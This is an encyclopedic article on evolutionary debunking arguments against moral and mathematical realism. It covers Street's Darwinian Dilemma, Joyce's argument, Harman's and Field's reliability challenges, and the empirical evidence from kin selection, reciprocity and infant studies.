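# Evolutionary debunking of moral and mathematical beliefs

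## Background: moral realism, undercutting evidence and the demand to explain reliability

In an evolutionary debunking argument, a philosopher claims that natural selection explains why people hold certain beliefs without assuming that the beliefs are true, and concludes that the beliefs, or a realist reading of them, lose their support. The usual target is morality. Most people think, for example, that a parent owes more to her own children than to the children of strangers. Ancestors who were inclined to think so left more descendants than those who were not, and this seems enough to explain why the belief is so common, whether or not it is true. Some philosophers conclude that nobody has good reason to hold moral beliefs, while others keep the beliefs and reject only moral realism. Many realists deny that anything troubling follows. The same reasoning seems to apply to arithmetic and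 logic, which few people are prepared to doubt, and much of the debate is about whether someone can debunk morality without debunking them too.

### Moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, actual or ideal. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, calls this "stance-independence", a term borrowed from the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, and illustrates it with the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. Realists think that, given what Hitler valued, he was depraved whatever anyone thinks of him, including Hitler himself, now or after any amount of reflection. The truth of the claim does depend on Hitler's own attitudes in one way, since he would not have been depraved had he valued peace and universal human rights.

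The words "actual or ideal" exclude even antirealist views on which people can make moral mistakes. Street's example is a constructivist who thinks that a person has a reason to do something exactly when she would judge so in reflective equilibrium, that is, once she had brought her evaluative judgments into agreement with one another. On this view, a man can have a reason to apologise even if he sincerely believes he has none. The view is still antirealist because the truth about his reasons comes from his own attitudes, once those attitudes are made consistent. Street's target includes every kind of evaluative claim, covering claims about what is worthwhile and about reasons for action as well as moral claims.

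Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists think moral facts are identical to natural facts, as water is to H2O, or are constituted by them. They can hold this view without being able to spell out the reduction. On this view, moral facts have effects, as other natural facts do. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are not natural facts and cause nothing. A non-naturalist who thinks cruelty is wrong therefore cannot say that its wrongness ever affected anyone's brain or our ancestors' chances of survival. This makes non-naturalism the most obvious target for a debunker, and Street treats naturalism separately, as a more complicated case.

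### Losing support without being refuted

Debunkers rely on undercutting evidence. The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a conclusion false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that one's ground for the conclusion still supports it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defeasible Reasoning*). Suppose a wall looks red to someone. If the painter tells her that he painted it white, she has a reason to think it is not red. If she learns instead that red lamps light the room, she has no such reason, since red walls also look red under red lamps, but the wall's appearance is no longer evidence that it is red. McGrath describes defeat in general as leaving the original ground in place but no longer able to justify the belief.

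The best-known illustration comes from Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), and Sinclair quotes and examines it in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. In Joyce's example, one pill makes whoever swallows it believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. You have always believed that he lost, and then you discover that somebody once slipped you the second pill. The discovery does not show that Napoleon won, but Joyce thinks it is enough to put your belief on "the dubious list".

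Evolution does not give us finished beliefs in this way, and Joyce argues only that it gave us moral concepts, while upbringing and circumstance settle much of what we do with them. He therefore changes the case so that the pill makes you form beliefs about Napoleon in general, and triggers in your surroundings that have no connection with Napoleon determine which beliefs you form. He reaches the same verdict. But the victim is now worse off, because someone who took the Waterloo pill can look up the battle, while someone whose whole way of thinking about Napoleon came from a pill has a harder time checking their beliefs. In the moral case, we have no record of the facts compiled by minds that natural selection did not shape.

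It is easy to slide from here into scepticism about everything. To guard against this, Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, compares two challenges to your belief that the wall in front of you is green. An optometrist reports that, according to her tests, you may be blue-green colourblind. A sceptic, who has done no tests, points out that all your senses might be deceiving you. Most of us dismiss the sceptic, but it would be foolish to dismiss the optometrist. Vavova argues that a debunker, like the optometrist, must produce evidence that moral beliefs in particular are probably mistaken. If she only demands a guarantee against error, her argument doesn't need evolution, and it threatens beliefs about physical objects as much as moral beliefs.

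### Harman's observation

The central premise of the debunking argument is older than its evolutionary version. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and Observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, asks the reader to imagine rounding a corner and seeing some young hoodlums set fire to a cat. You see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman compares this with a physicist who sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Both judgments are immediate, and both draw on a good deal of background theory, but they differ in how we explain them. In the physicist's case, it is reasonable to suppose that there really was a proton, which caused the trail, which reflected light into his eye. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, his having it would be no evidence of a proton. To explain your thought about the cat, we seem to need only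 the fire, the cat and your moral sensibility, and whether the act really is wrong appears to make no difference.

Harman considers an awkward case in which the children burn the cat precisely because doing so is wrong. The wrongness might then seem to explain the act and, through the act, your observation of it. He answers that the children are moved by their belief that it is wrong rather than by the wrongness itself.

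Harman mentions upbringing as a possible source of the moral sense, and his argument makes no use of natural selection. An evolutionary account is one way to explain where that sense came from. In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane uses "Harman's Thesis" for the general claim that some explanation of our moral beliefs does not imply that they are true. He considers this claim relatively uncontroversial, but thinks it is controversial to conclude from it that our moral beliefs lose their support.

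Naturalists can resist even the thesis. Sinclair gives the example of Jo, who believes that the water in the pipes has frozen because the H2O in the pipes has frozen. The explanation does not mention water, yet it would be silly to tell Jo that water had nothing to do with her belief. Similarly, if the wrongness of burning the cat consists in the agony it causes for the sake of amusement, then an explanation that cites the agony cites the wrongness under another description. Non-naturalists cannot make this reply. Harman did not think his observation settled the matter. He notes that hypotheses about the average American never help to explain what we observe of any particular American, yet we have evidence for such hypotheses.

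He also thought mathematics was better supported than ethics. Nobody is in causal contact with the number 12, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so observation supports mathematics indirectly. This may give us reason to believe in numbers, but it does not explain how mathematicians come to be right about them.

### The same problem in mathematics

Paul Benacerraf (1973) had raised that difficulty four years earlier in *Mathematical Truth*, which begins from two conflicting concerns. One is that mathematical sentences should be true in the same way as other sentences. "There are two prime numbers between 10 and 15" has the same grammar as "There are two chairs between the door and the window", so if certain chairs make the second true, certain numbers should make the first true. The other concern is that an account of mathematical truth should fit a reasonable account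 of how people know things. Benacerraf favored a causal theory, on which a person knows something only if she is causally related to the things it is about. Numbers, as realists usually conceive them, cause nothing, so if numbers make arithmetic true, it seems that no one can know that it is true.

The causal theory did not last. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, recalls that it copes badly with knowledge of general truths and of distant events, and that its originator, Alvin Goldman, had meant it for empirical knowledge only. Benacerraf's worry survived it, mainly because of Hartry Field, who restated the problem in *Realism, Mathematics and Modality* (1989) without assuming any theory of what knowledge is. Field grants the realist a great deal: that mathematical objects exist, that the standard theories describe them correctly, even that there are good reasons to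 believe in them. He then draws attention to a pattern that the realist has to accept. Berry, in *Coincidence Avoidance and Formulating the Access Problem*, writes it as a schema, which should hold for most mathematical sentences φ:

*Reliably, if mathematicians accept φ, then φ.*

Field asks what explains this pattern, given that the facts and the beliefs do not cause each other. He argues that if an explanation appears impossible in principle, that tends to undermine belief in mathematical objects, whatever reasons we had for it. This demand for an explanation is the reliability challenge. In a later paper (2005), Field expressed the thought behind it by saying that we lose our entitlement to a theory if it would be a huge coincidence for our beliefs about its subject matter to be correct.

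Suppose a woman in Lisbon has firm opinions about what a school in Norway served for lunch on every day of last year, and each opinion seems obvious to her. Once she accepts that no letter, phone call or common source connects her opinions with the school, she should stop trusting them, and she can see this without checking any menus.

Field asks the mathematical realist for the kind of explanation we can give for eyesight. A person who trusts her eyes can use what she has learned with their help, about evolution and the nervous system, to explain why they are mostly right. Field does not ask for a proof that would satisfy a sceptic, which nobody can give for eyesight either, but he complains that the mathematical realist seems to lack even this kind of explanation. The realist need not have the explanation already, since people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone could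 say how eyes work. Clarke-Doane adds that the challenge arises wherever someone takes a body of truths to be independent of human minds and languages, and does not depend on the strangeness of numbers as objects. A moral realist who believes in no peculiar objects therefore has to answer it as well.

### Why the basic truths are thought to be necessary

Most philosophers hold that the basic truths of mathematics and morality, if there are any, are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. For example, 13 would still have been prime if there had been no planets or people. Pure mathematics does not concern anything that might have been different, so it is hard to see what change in the world could make its theorems false.

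Many moral truths are contingent. Hitler was wicked, for example, but he might have turned out decent. The claim of necessity applies to what Clarke-Doane calls explanatorily basic beliefs, which state the conditions under which something has a moral property. The usual argument for it is that two acts cannot differ only morally. If one is wrong and the other permissible, some other difference between them, such as motive, consequence or consent, must explain why. Suppose an act is wrong, and D is a complete description of the act and its circumstances in non-moral terms. Any possible act that fits D must also be wrong, because otherwise it would differ from the first act only morally. So "whatever fits D is wrong" is necessarily true. The same is true of a shorter principle if it fully states which of the features described in D make the act wrong.

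Field himself disagrees about the mathematical case. He thinks there are no numbers but there might have been. In *A Reductio Ad Surdum?*, Hale and Wright (1994) dispute this position.

Necessity gives the realist a suspiciously easy answer to the reliability challenge. Mathematicians accept what follows from certain axioms. The axioms are necessarily true, and so is whatever follows from them, so mathematicians are reliable and would be in any situation where they kept the same axioms. Berry, who takes the point from Øystein Linnebo, grants that this explains something but thinks it leaves the original worry untouched, because it doesn't explain how mathematicians hit on true axioms. She gives a moral counterpart. Suppose that wherever intelligence evolves, selection favors valuing twice as much generosity toward close family as toward others, and that exactly twice as much is necessarily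 the right amount. Creatures everywhere would then get this question right, but the match between their values and the moral truth would look just as much like a coincidence.

Berry concludes that the challenge is best left in terms of coincidence. On this view, the challenge counts against a realist theory to the extent that accepting the theory means accepting a coincidence that less realist rivals avoid. Clarke-Doane doubts that any worry remains if we have no reason to think our beliefs could easily have been false.

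### From Ruse and Wilson to Street and Joyce

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson brought evolution into the argument. In 1985 they called ethics an illusion that natural selection put in place to make us cooperate, a line Ruse (2009) uses as the epigraph to *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson (1986) argued that evolution makes an objective morality redundant, since we would think about right and wrong as we do even if there were none, and they concluded that there is none. This does not follow, because a belief we would have held anyway may still be true. Also, if basic moral truths are necessary, it is unclear what situation without them we are supposed to imagine. Twenty years later, Joyce and Street each drew a more careful conclusion. Joyce held that our moral beliefs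 come from a process independent of their truth, so we have no grounds for thinking them true or false. Street used a dilemma about how selection and moral truth are related to argue against realism, but not against moral judgment itself.

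## The evolutionary premise: how much of moral judgment does selection explain?

Street and Joyce each rely on a hypothesis about human prehistory that neither claims to have proved. Street's argument is conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she supposes. She is sceptical about the details of her account but thinks the outline is secure enough to argue from. She holds that natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of our evaluative judgments, alongside culture, history, random genetic drift and rational reflection.

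Her evidence begins with six judgments that she takes to be common across times and cultures. She contrasts them with six that hardly anyone makes.

| Widely held judgment | Reversed judgment | Street's explanation of the first |
|---|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, that is a reason to do it. | It is a reason not to do it. | Individual survival |
| If something would serve a relative's interests, that is a reason to do it. | It is a reason not to do it. | Kin selection |
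| We owe more help to our own children than to strangers. | We owe more help to strangers. | Kin selection |
| If someone has treated you well, you have reason to treat them well. | You have reason to harm them. | Reciprocal altruism |
| Altruists deserve admiration and reward. | Altruists deserve dislike and punishment. | Reciprocal altruism |
| If someone has deliberately harmed you, you have reason to shun or punish them. | You have reason to seek them out and reward them. | Reciprocal altruism |

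Creatures that accepted the reversed judgments would walk off cliffs, attack their own young, and soon die out. Street says that if people everywhere made such judgments, this would be powerful evidence that selection had little influence on our values. Because people instead make the judgments in the first column, she concludes that selection had a great deal of influence.

The contrast is weaker evidence for natural selection than it looks. A community that punished altruists and rewarded aggressors would fall apart whether its members had inherited these attitudes or learned them, so we would also expect the judgments in the first column if culture alone had shaped morality. A realist may add that people accept these judgments because they can see that they are true. Natural selection is a better explanation than these alternatives only if the biological theories in the last column add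 support for it.

### Kin selection and reciprocal altruism

Kin selection explains how a gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread even though helping is costly. The relatives may carry copies of the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, helping spreads when

*rB* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. Suppose a woman who shares her food in a drought will raise one child fewer, and whoever receives the food will raise three more. If the recipient is her sister, *rB* is 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, so selection favors sharing. If the recipient is her cousin, *rB* is only 0.375, and selection favors keeping the food.

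The same rule predicts quarrels within families. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favors her moving food from one to another whenever the second gains more than the first loses. But a child is only half as closely related to a full sibling as to itself, so selection favors the child giving up the food only if the sibling gains more than twice what the child loses. Arnon Levy and Yair Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, conclude from such cases that merely citing kin selection explains little about family morality. This seems too harsh on Street's second judgment, which makes a relative's interests only one reason among others, so that a large enough loss to oneself can outweigh it.

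Reciprocal altruism is meant to explain why non-relatives help each other. Suppose two people meet ten times, and at each meeting each can give up 1 unit to provide the other with 3. Someone who plays Tit-for-Tat helps at the first meeting and afterwards copies whatever the other did last time. Two Tit-for-Tat players each gain 2 per meeting, or 20 over the ten meetings. A cheat who never helps gets 3 from a Tit-for-Tat player at the first meeting and nothing after that, while the Tit-for-Tat player loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. In a population that pairs off at random, Tit-for-Tat does better than cheating once more than 1 in 18 people play it. A single Tit-for-Tat player among cheats does worse than they do, so something else has to make the strategy common enough to spread.

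These cases are idealized. Levy and Levy point out that most models of reciprocity involve two players who differ only in strategy, while moral rules govern groups whose members have different ranks and different claims to what they are dividing. They also raise the more basic difficulty that the models explain behavior. An ant that feeds its sisters is altruistic in the biologist's sense regardless of its mental states, if it has any. Hamilton's rule does not address the thought that one *ought* to help.

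### From inherited tendencies to reflective judgments

Street sketches how the behavior and the thought are connected. She thinks our ancestors inherited "basic evaluative tendencies", which are unreflective, wordless inclinations to experience one thing as calling for another. A bird that feels some pull toward feeding its chicks has a primitive tendency of this kind, and a chimpanzee that experiences a threat to its offspring as demanding a protective response has a more sophisticated one. Street doesn't claim that anyone inherits a belief such as that we should help those who help us. Natural selection can act only on heritable differences, and she thinks that if some people accept this belief and others don't, the cause is mostly culture or upbringing. The tendencies are much older than the ability to put them into words and question them, and Street thinks that many of our moral judgments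 are reflective endorsements of tendencies we share with other animals.

Selection's influence on judgment is therefore indirect. We can reject a tendency on reflection, and culture can lead us to judgments far removed from it. But Street holds that if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgments would have differed too, in loosely corresponding ways. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males would often feel that the situation demanded killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If we had evolved like bonobos, we would feel that sex with all kinds of partners was called for in all kinds of circumstances. If we had evolved like social insects, we would value our own survival mainly for its use to the community. Darwin made a similar point in 1871, suggesting that people raised like hive bees would think it a sacred duty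 for unmarried females to kill their brothers.

An animal that already helps its kin does not obviously gain anything by judging that it should. Joyce, who holds that selection gave us moral concepts rather than particular moral beliefs, answers that moral judgment helps us resist temptation. The rewards of cooperation are often distant, while the rewards of cheating are immediate, and people who regard cheating as forbidden will resist it better than those who merely calculate that honesty is in their interest. Levy and Levy reply that people who must store food before winter face the same kind of temptation, so by Joyce's reasoning selection should also have strengthened our sense of what is prudent and of what we have reason to believe. That would be a problem for Joyce, who wants to cast doubt on moral judgments but not on judgments about evidence, because his own argument depends on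 them.

### Apes, infants and other cultures

Street's evidence from other primates is thin. She says that when one chimpanzee shares food with another, grooms it or backs it in the hierarchy, the other seems to treat this as counting in favor of similar help in return. She gives no figures and grants that such claims need to be stated more precisely and tested thoroughly.

Psychologists have done much more work on infants, who have had little time to learn a moral code. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill, a helper who pushed it up and a hinderer who pushed it down. Most of the infants then preferred the helper. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes another experiment, in which one puppet dropped a ball, a second returned it and a third took it away. Five-month-olds tended to reach for the puppet that returned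 the ball, and three-month-olds tended to look at it. Moral nativists, who think some moral capacities are innate, have drawn on results like these.

The results have not replicated well. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two repetitions of an experiment in which puppets helped or hindered someone opening a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper, but neither repetition found a reliable preference. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues) reports a repetition of the hill experiment in 37 laboratories, with 567 infants in the final sample. About 49% of those who watched the social version chose the helper, which is what random choice would produce.

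Researchers also disagree about what a preference for helpers would mean. In the original hill experiment, the climber bounced when it reached the top. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* reports that infants' choices shifted easily when the timing of the bouncing changed, which suggests that the infants may just have liked the bouncing. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that infants prefer the helper when the climber gazes toward its goal, which lets them tell what it is trying to do.

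*Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and young children, describes an experiment that bears more directly on reciprocity. Children aged two and a half could pull a lever that rewarded both themselves and another child or one that rewarded only themselves, and most chose to reward both. The children then swapped roles. If they had been playing Tit-for-Tat, their choices would have depended on whether the other child had been generous, but they did not.

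The infant studies do not give Street's premise the firm support that nativists once hoped for, but none of this refutes her. A moral tendency might be inherited and still appear late, as beards do in men.

The cross-cultural evidence is just as mixed. Joyce relies on the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that American children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones at about age three. Such a child thinks hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but doesn't think the same of wearing pyjamas to school. Levy and Levy collect later, conflicting findings. Richard Shweder reported in 1985 that Indians moralised matters of food, clothing and sex that Americans treated as convention. Other studies found that some children do not draw the distinction until their late teens, and brain-imaging studies have found no region active in all and only moral judgments.

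Levy and Levy also look for the universal moral content that Street needs. Nearly every society forbids incest, but societies differ greatly about which relatives count. Perhaps every society forbids some kinds of harm, but some have allowed people to harm outsiders, women or disabled people. Economists have tested reciprocity by having people in many societies, including 15 small-scale ones, play games in which they divide or contribute money. The offers people made and the offers they would accept both differed substantially between societies. Levy and Levy conclude that reciprocity is a common theme but not a universal norm. Street could accept this, since a common theme with many local versions is roughly what we would expect if evolved tendencies influenced judgment only loosely. But we would also expect it if different cultures had worked out their own solutions to the same problems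 of living together.

### Culture, by-products and the difficulty of testing

Street's examples may also be cherry-picked. Levy and Levy mention widespread beliefs with no obvious reproductive benefit, for example that racism is deplorable and that we should protect the interests of future generations. They also mention beliefs that would seem to increase a person's number of descendants but are far from widespread, for example that contraception is wrong or that a man may kill his stepchildren. Street can reply that culture and reflection have overridden the underlying tendencies in these cases, and perhaps they have. But if she counts every belief that fits her hypothesis as support and attributes the rest to culture, it is hard to see what would count against it. Testing the hypothesis would require independent evidence of what the tendencies were and whether they were heritable. Studies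 of the heritability of moral and political attitudes in people today have given mixed results.

Natural selection is also far too slow to explain how attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed within a few centuries or even decades. Levy and Levy say that most scientists who study the question think culture is the main influence on the content of moral norms, with biology playing a minor role.

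Whether this helps the realist depends on what drives the cultural process. If a norm spreads because it makes a group larger or its rulers more secure, the debunker can make much the same argument about cultural selection as about natural selection. But people also learn from one another by noticing inconsistencies and weighing evidence, which is how mathematics and science have advanced. If moral norms spread partly in this way, the debunker's case is weaker, because she can no longer assume that the norms' origins have nothing to do with their truth.

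The same holds if moral judgment is a by-product of some other trait that selection favored. Nobody thinks our ancestors left more descendants by doing calculus, yet we trust the general intelligence that makes calculus possible. A by-product explanation helps the realist if moral judgment is an exercise of that intelligence, but not if it is a side effect of emotions that bonded parents to infants, because the debunker can then make her argument about those emotions.

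A debunker may not need to claim that moral judgment is an adaptation. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, rejects the usual arguments from selection but thinks that another evolutionary argument works. A whale's tail is horizontal because of the animals it descends from, and Mogensen suggests that our moral outlook may similarly reflect accidents of our ancestry.

### Ultimate causes, proximate causes and dice

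In a later paper (2015), Mogensen argued that debunkers confuse two kinds of explanation, which the biologist Ernst Mayr had distinguished in 1961 using the example of bird migration. The ultimate explanation of why a species migrates describes how spending different seasons in different places benefited its ancestors. The proximate explanation describes how living birds learn the route and detect when to leave. Both can be correct. Mogensen argued that even if truth played no part in the ultimate explanation of our moral beliefs, it might play a part in the proximate one, because people today might form those beliefs by recognising moral facts.

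Levy and Levy (2016), in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, accept the distinction between ultimate and proximate explanations but deny that it defeats the debunker, because ultimate explanations are evidence about proximate ones. Suppose that a species of thrush began to migrate when North and Central America differed much less in climate than they do now. The birds then probably respond to the climate rather than rigidly follow a fixed north-south route. Similarly, if selection gave our ancestors no capacity to detect moral truth, and we inherited our ways of forming moral beliefs from them, we probably lack that capacity too. Mogensen's objection therefore shows that the debunking argument is probabilistic rather than a proof, but the argument still threatens the realist. The threat is smaller if the inherited mechanisms are flexible, since people in a suitable environment might learn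 to correct their judgments.

Selection can explain the makeup of a group without explaining why a particular member has the selected trait. Schechter's *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* illustrates this with many sets of five fair dice, each set in its own color. Someone rolls them all and throws away every set that does not come up all sixes. The chance of five sixes is 1 in 7,776, so out of 77,760 sets about ten would remain. Selection explains why the remaining collection contains only sets that came up all sixes, but if the faded blue set is among them, it came up all sixes by luck. Likewise, natural selection can explain why a trait is common in a population, but inheritance and chance mutation explain why a particular animal has it.

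Louise Hanson builds an objection on this distinction in *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. She borrows an example from Elliott Sober, in which a school admits to a class only children who can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not how any particular child learned to read. In the same way, selection may explain why the world is full of people who think parents owe more to their own children, and each of them may still have formed that belief in a respectable way. Joyce's Napoleon pill is different because it causes the person who swallows it to hold a belief. Some philosophers of biology, notably Karen Neander, hold that selection does help to explain the traits of individuals, by explaining why the genes they could inherit became common. Hanson replies that this explanation still relies on frequencies and has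 no bearing on whether anyone's belief is justified.

If Hanson is right, the debunker's evolutionary story would not support her conclusion even if all of it were true. But the realist usually claims that people in general are right about many basic moral matters, and this is a claim about a population. Similarly, Schechter says of logic that a few reliable thinkers in a vast and varied population would not be surprising, but that it is striking if nearly everyone is reliable. Sober's school admitted pupils by testing their reading. If it had admitted them by shoe color, it would be puzzling that they could all read well, and we would want to know what had happened to them before they arrived. Hanson grants that realists may need to explain how people come to know moral facts, but she thinks they would need to do so even if natural selection had played no part.

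## Street's dilemma and Joyce's argument

Street's argument is about people in general rather than any one believer. Realists believe that many widely held evaluative judgments are true, and many of these are also judgments that selection would have favored. She asks realists how the two are related. They can deny that selection had any relation to evaluative truth, or they can say that it had one, and she thinks both answers fail. She calls this the Darwinian Dilemma. In numbered steps, it runs as follows:

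1. Natural selection has greatly influenced the content of our evaluative judgments.
2. If realism is true, this influence either had no relation to evaluative truth or had one.
3. If it had none, most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken.
4. If it had one, selection must have favored certain judgments because they were true.
5. Selection did not favor them because they were true.
6. So if realism is true, most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken.
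7. It is not the case that most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken.
8. So realism is false.

Street does not list step 7 as a premise, but she relies on it when she calls the sceptical result far-fetched.

### If selection had no relation to moral truth

Street compares a realist who denies any relation between evolution and moral truth to a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The wind and tides have nothing to do with where she wants to go, so she will reach Bermuda only by luck. The moral case would require enormous luck, because people could have valued so many other things. They could have thought that killing infants is admirable, that plants matter more than human beings, or that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Suppose there are four basic moral questions, each with twenty possible answers, only one of which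 is right. If selection shaped people's answers independently of the truth, and every combination was equally likely to be true, the chance of getting all four right would be 1 in 160,000.

A realist will object to treating every conceivable answer as equally likely, with the badness of pain as just one possibility among many. In a later paper (2011), Street wrote that, as far as our concepts go, "the independent normative truth could be anything". The philosopher Selim Berker quotes this in a seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), and replies that concepts alone never settle what is valuable. If we had to rule out every conceivable alternative before trusting our values, nobody could do it, and antirealists would be no better off than realists.

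A realist may also reply that people have spent thousands of years questioning the values they grew up with, and that this reflection can correct for evolution's influence. Street accepts that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she points out that it tests evaluative judgments only against other evaluative judgments. Suppose a man who has always favored his own tribe decides that this is unfair, because nobody chooses which tribe to be born into. He is relying on another evaluative judgment, that people should not lose out because of something they did not choose. If he doubts that judgment too, he will need yet another to test it. He never compares his values with the moral facts themselves, so if the judgments he started with were mostly mistaken, the ones he uses to correct them probably are as well. Street likens this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated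 tools.

Scientists also test beliefs against other beliefs, so on its own this reply would undermine science too. Street answers that our beliefs about our surroundings did not start out mostly mistaken, because selection favored ancestors who noticed real cliffs and predators. Reflection therefore fails in ethics only if our starting moral judgments were mostly mistaken. If selection distorted only some of them, we could check those against the rest. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, suggests looking for moral beliefs that do not seem to have helped anyone reproduce, such as the belief that we should show compassion to vulnerable strangers. He admits that selection may have produced even these indirectly.

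### If selection favored true judgments

Street thinks the realist's better option is to say that there was a relation between natural selection and evaluative truths. The obvious suggestion is that our ancestors benefited from recognizing these truths. Derek Parfit suggested to her that selection may have favored our ability to respond to reasons, just as it favored speed in cheetahs and long necks in giraffes. She calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. According to its rival, the adaptive link account, certain judgments spread because they linked our ancestors' circumstances to behavior that helped them reproduce, whether or not the judgments were true. The reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface forms a link of this kind, as does the mechanism that snaps a Venus flytrap shut on an insect.

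Take the judgment that we should help those who help us. Suppose a hunter comes home with nothing and his neighbor feeds him. A month later she is hungry, and he thinks he ought to feed her. On both accounts, he thinks this because people inclined to think this way left more descendants. On the tracking account, past help really is a reason to help in return, and our ancestors benefited from coming to see that it is. On the adaptive link account, the thought was useful because it led them to share their food, and people who returned favors went on receiving them.

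The hunter does have to be right about who fed him, or he will waste his food on the wrong person. Street assigns this task to our capacity for factual judgment. The evaluative judgment only links the fact that his neighbor helped him to the response of helping her, and this link benefits him just as much even if past help is not really a reason for anything.

Street compares the two accounts on parsimony, clarity and explanatory power. The adaptive link account is more parsimonious because it involves only the judgments, the behavior and its effects, while the tracking account adds evaluative truths. A realist may not mind this, since she already believes in evaluative truths for other reasons. But the tracking account also requires those truths to have affected who survived, and a non-naturalist holds that moral facts cause nothing.

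Clarity is a bigger problem for the realist. Noticing a fire or a predator helps an animal because the fire can burn it and the predator can eat it. But most animals would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and the organs needed to detect them would use energy. She therefore has to explain why it was useful to know non-natural truths in particular, such as truths about gratitude, which can't injure an animal as a fire or a predator can.

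The tracking account also explains less. On the adaptive link account, hardly anyone thinks that purple things call for screaming because screaming at them would have been useless or harmful to our ancestors. A defender of the tracking account can say only that purple things do not call for it. Street also mentions the common inclination to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. She can explain it because people who favored their own group mostly favored relatives and those likely to return the favor. A realist who thinks the inclination is mistaken cannot explain it as tracking a moral truth, so she needs another explanation, and Street's is the natural candidate.

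The adaptive link account also has gaps, as Berker points out. It assumes that when people judge that they should do something, they are moved to do it. But some evaluative judgments, such as that an act is permitted but not required, do not seem to motivate us either way. It is also unclear why selection did not produce the motives without the judgments. Berker expects the full explanation to be more complicated than Street's. These gaps do little to support the tracking account, though, because recognising a moral truth could not have helped our ancestors survive unless it changed what they did.

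Step 4 is more vulnerable. Street says that a realist who asserts a relation must accept the tracking account. Berker replies that she uses "tracking account" in two senses. The broad sense is only that selection tended to lead us toward true judgments, while the narrow sense adds that it did so because making true judgments helped our ancestors reproduce. Street's criticisms apply to the narrow claim, but a realist needs only the broad one. This leaves room for third-factor explanations, in which something else explains both a judgment's usefulness and its truth.

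### Naturalism, by-products and other causes

Naturalists may think they can accept the tracking account as it stands. If goodness is a natural property, such as promoting people's wellbeing, our ancestors could have noticed it much as they noticed cliffs. Street replies that we still have to find out which natural property goodness is, and that naturalists do this by relying on evaluative judgments that selection has influenced. If selection had made us admire conquest above everything else, we would have identified goodness with whatever promotes conquest, and a realist must say that we would have been wrong. Realists therefore need to explain how selection led us to the right identification, and it is even harder to see how knowing which natural property goodness is could have helped anyone survive. Some naturalists would say instead that if we had valued conquest, goodness would have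 been a different property. Street counts them as antirealists and does not argue against them.

Street gives a similar answer to realists who say that we grasp moral truth as a by-product of some other ability, just as we grasp astrophysics. Grasping independent moral truths would presumably take a specialised capacity, and she thinks such a capacity is no more likely than a working eye to have arisen as an accidental side effect. So the underlying ability must already have involved some grasp of evaluative truth, and the realist has to explain where that grasp came from.

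Street says that any other cause could replace evolution in the dilemma, provided that it influenced enough of our judgments and that we can explain its influence better without evaluative truth than with it.

### Joyce's argument

Joyce argues more directly from the origin of moral judgment to its lack of justification. An early version of his argument appears in his book *The Myth of Morality* (2001). Berker reconstructs it in a lecture handout, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), roughly like this:

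1. We evolved to make moral judgments because making them improved our ancestors' reproductive fitness.
2. Making them would have improved our ancestors' fitness even if the judgments had not been true.
3. So we would have evolved to make moral judgments even if they had not been true.
4. So we evolved to make moral judgments irrespective of their truth.
5. So our moral judgments are unjustified.

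The argument would fail without step 2, since a judgment may be useful because it is true. A judgment about where the lions are, for example, is usually useful for this reason. To support step 5, Joyce describes a man called John who believes that Sally is out to get him. John's psychiatrist tells us that John is paranoid about Sally and would believe this whatever she did. Joyce thinks that John's belief then gives us no reason to suspect Sally.

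Joyce later expressed the idea by saying that his genealogy of moral judgment (his account of where it came from) nowhere presupposes that moral beliefs are true. Sinclair contrasts this with beliefs about boulders. To explain why people can think about boulders, we have to mention that boulders existed and that knowing where they were helped our ancestors. To explain why people think cheating is wrong, Joyce mentions groups that depended on cooperation and how this thought affected people who might otherwise have cheated. He does not need to add that cheating really is wrong.

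Naturalists can answer Joyce as they answer Harman, by saying that the evolutionary explanation includes the wrongness under another description. Joyce rejects this because he thinks moral requirements are inescapable and rationally authoritative. On his view, a burglar who enjoys his work and never gets caught still must not steal, and he has a reason not to, whatever he wants. Joyce argues that no natural fact could place such a requirement on him.

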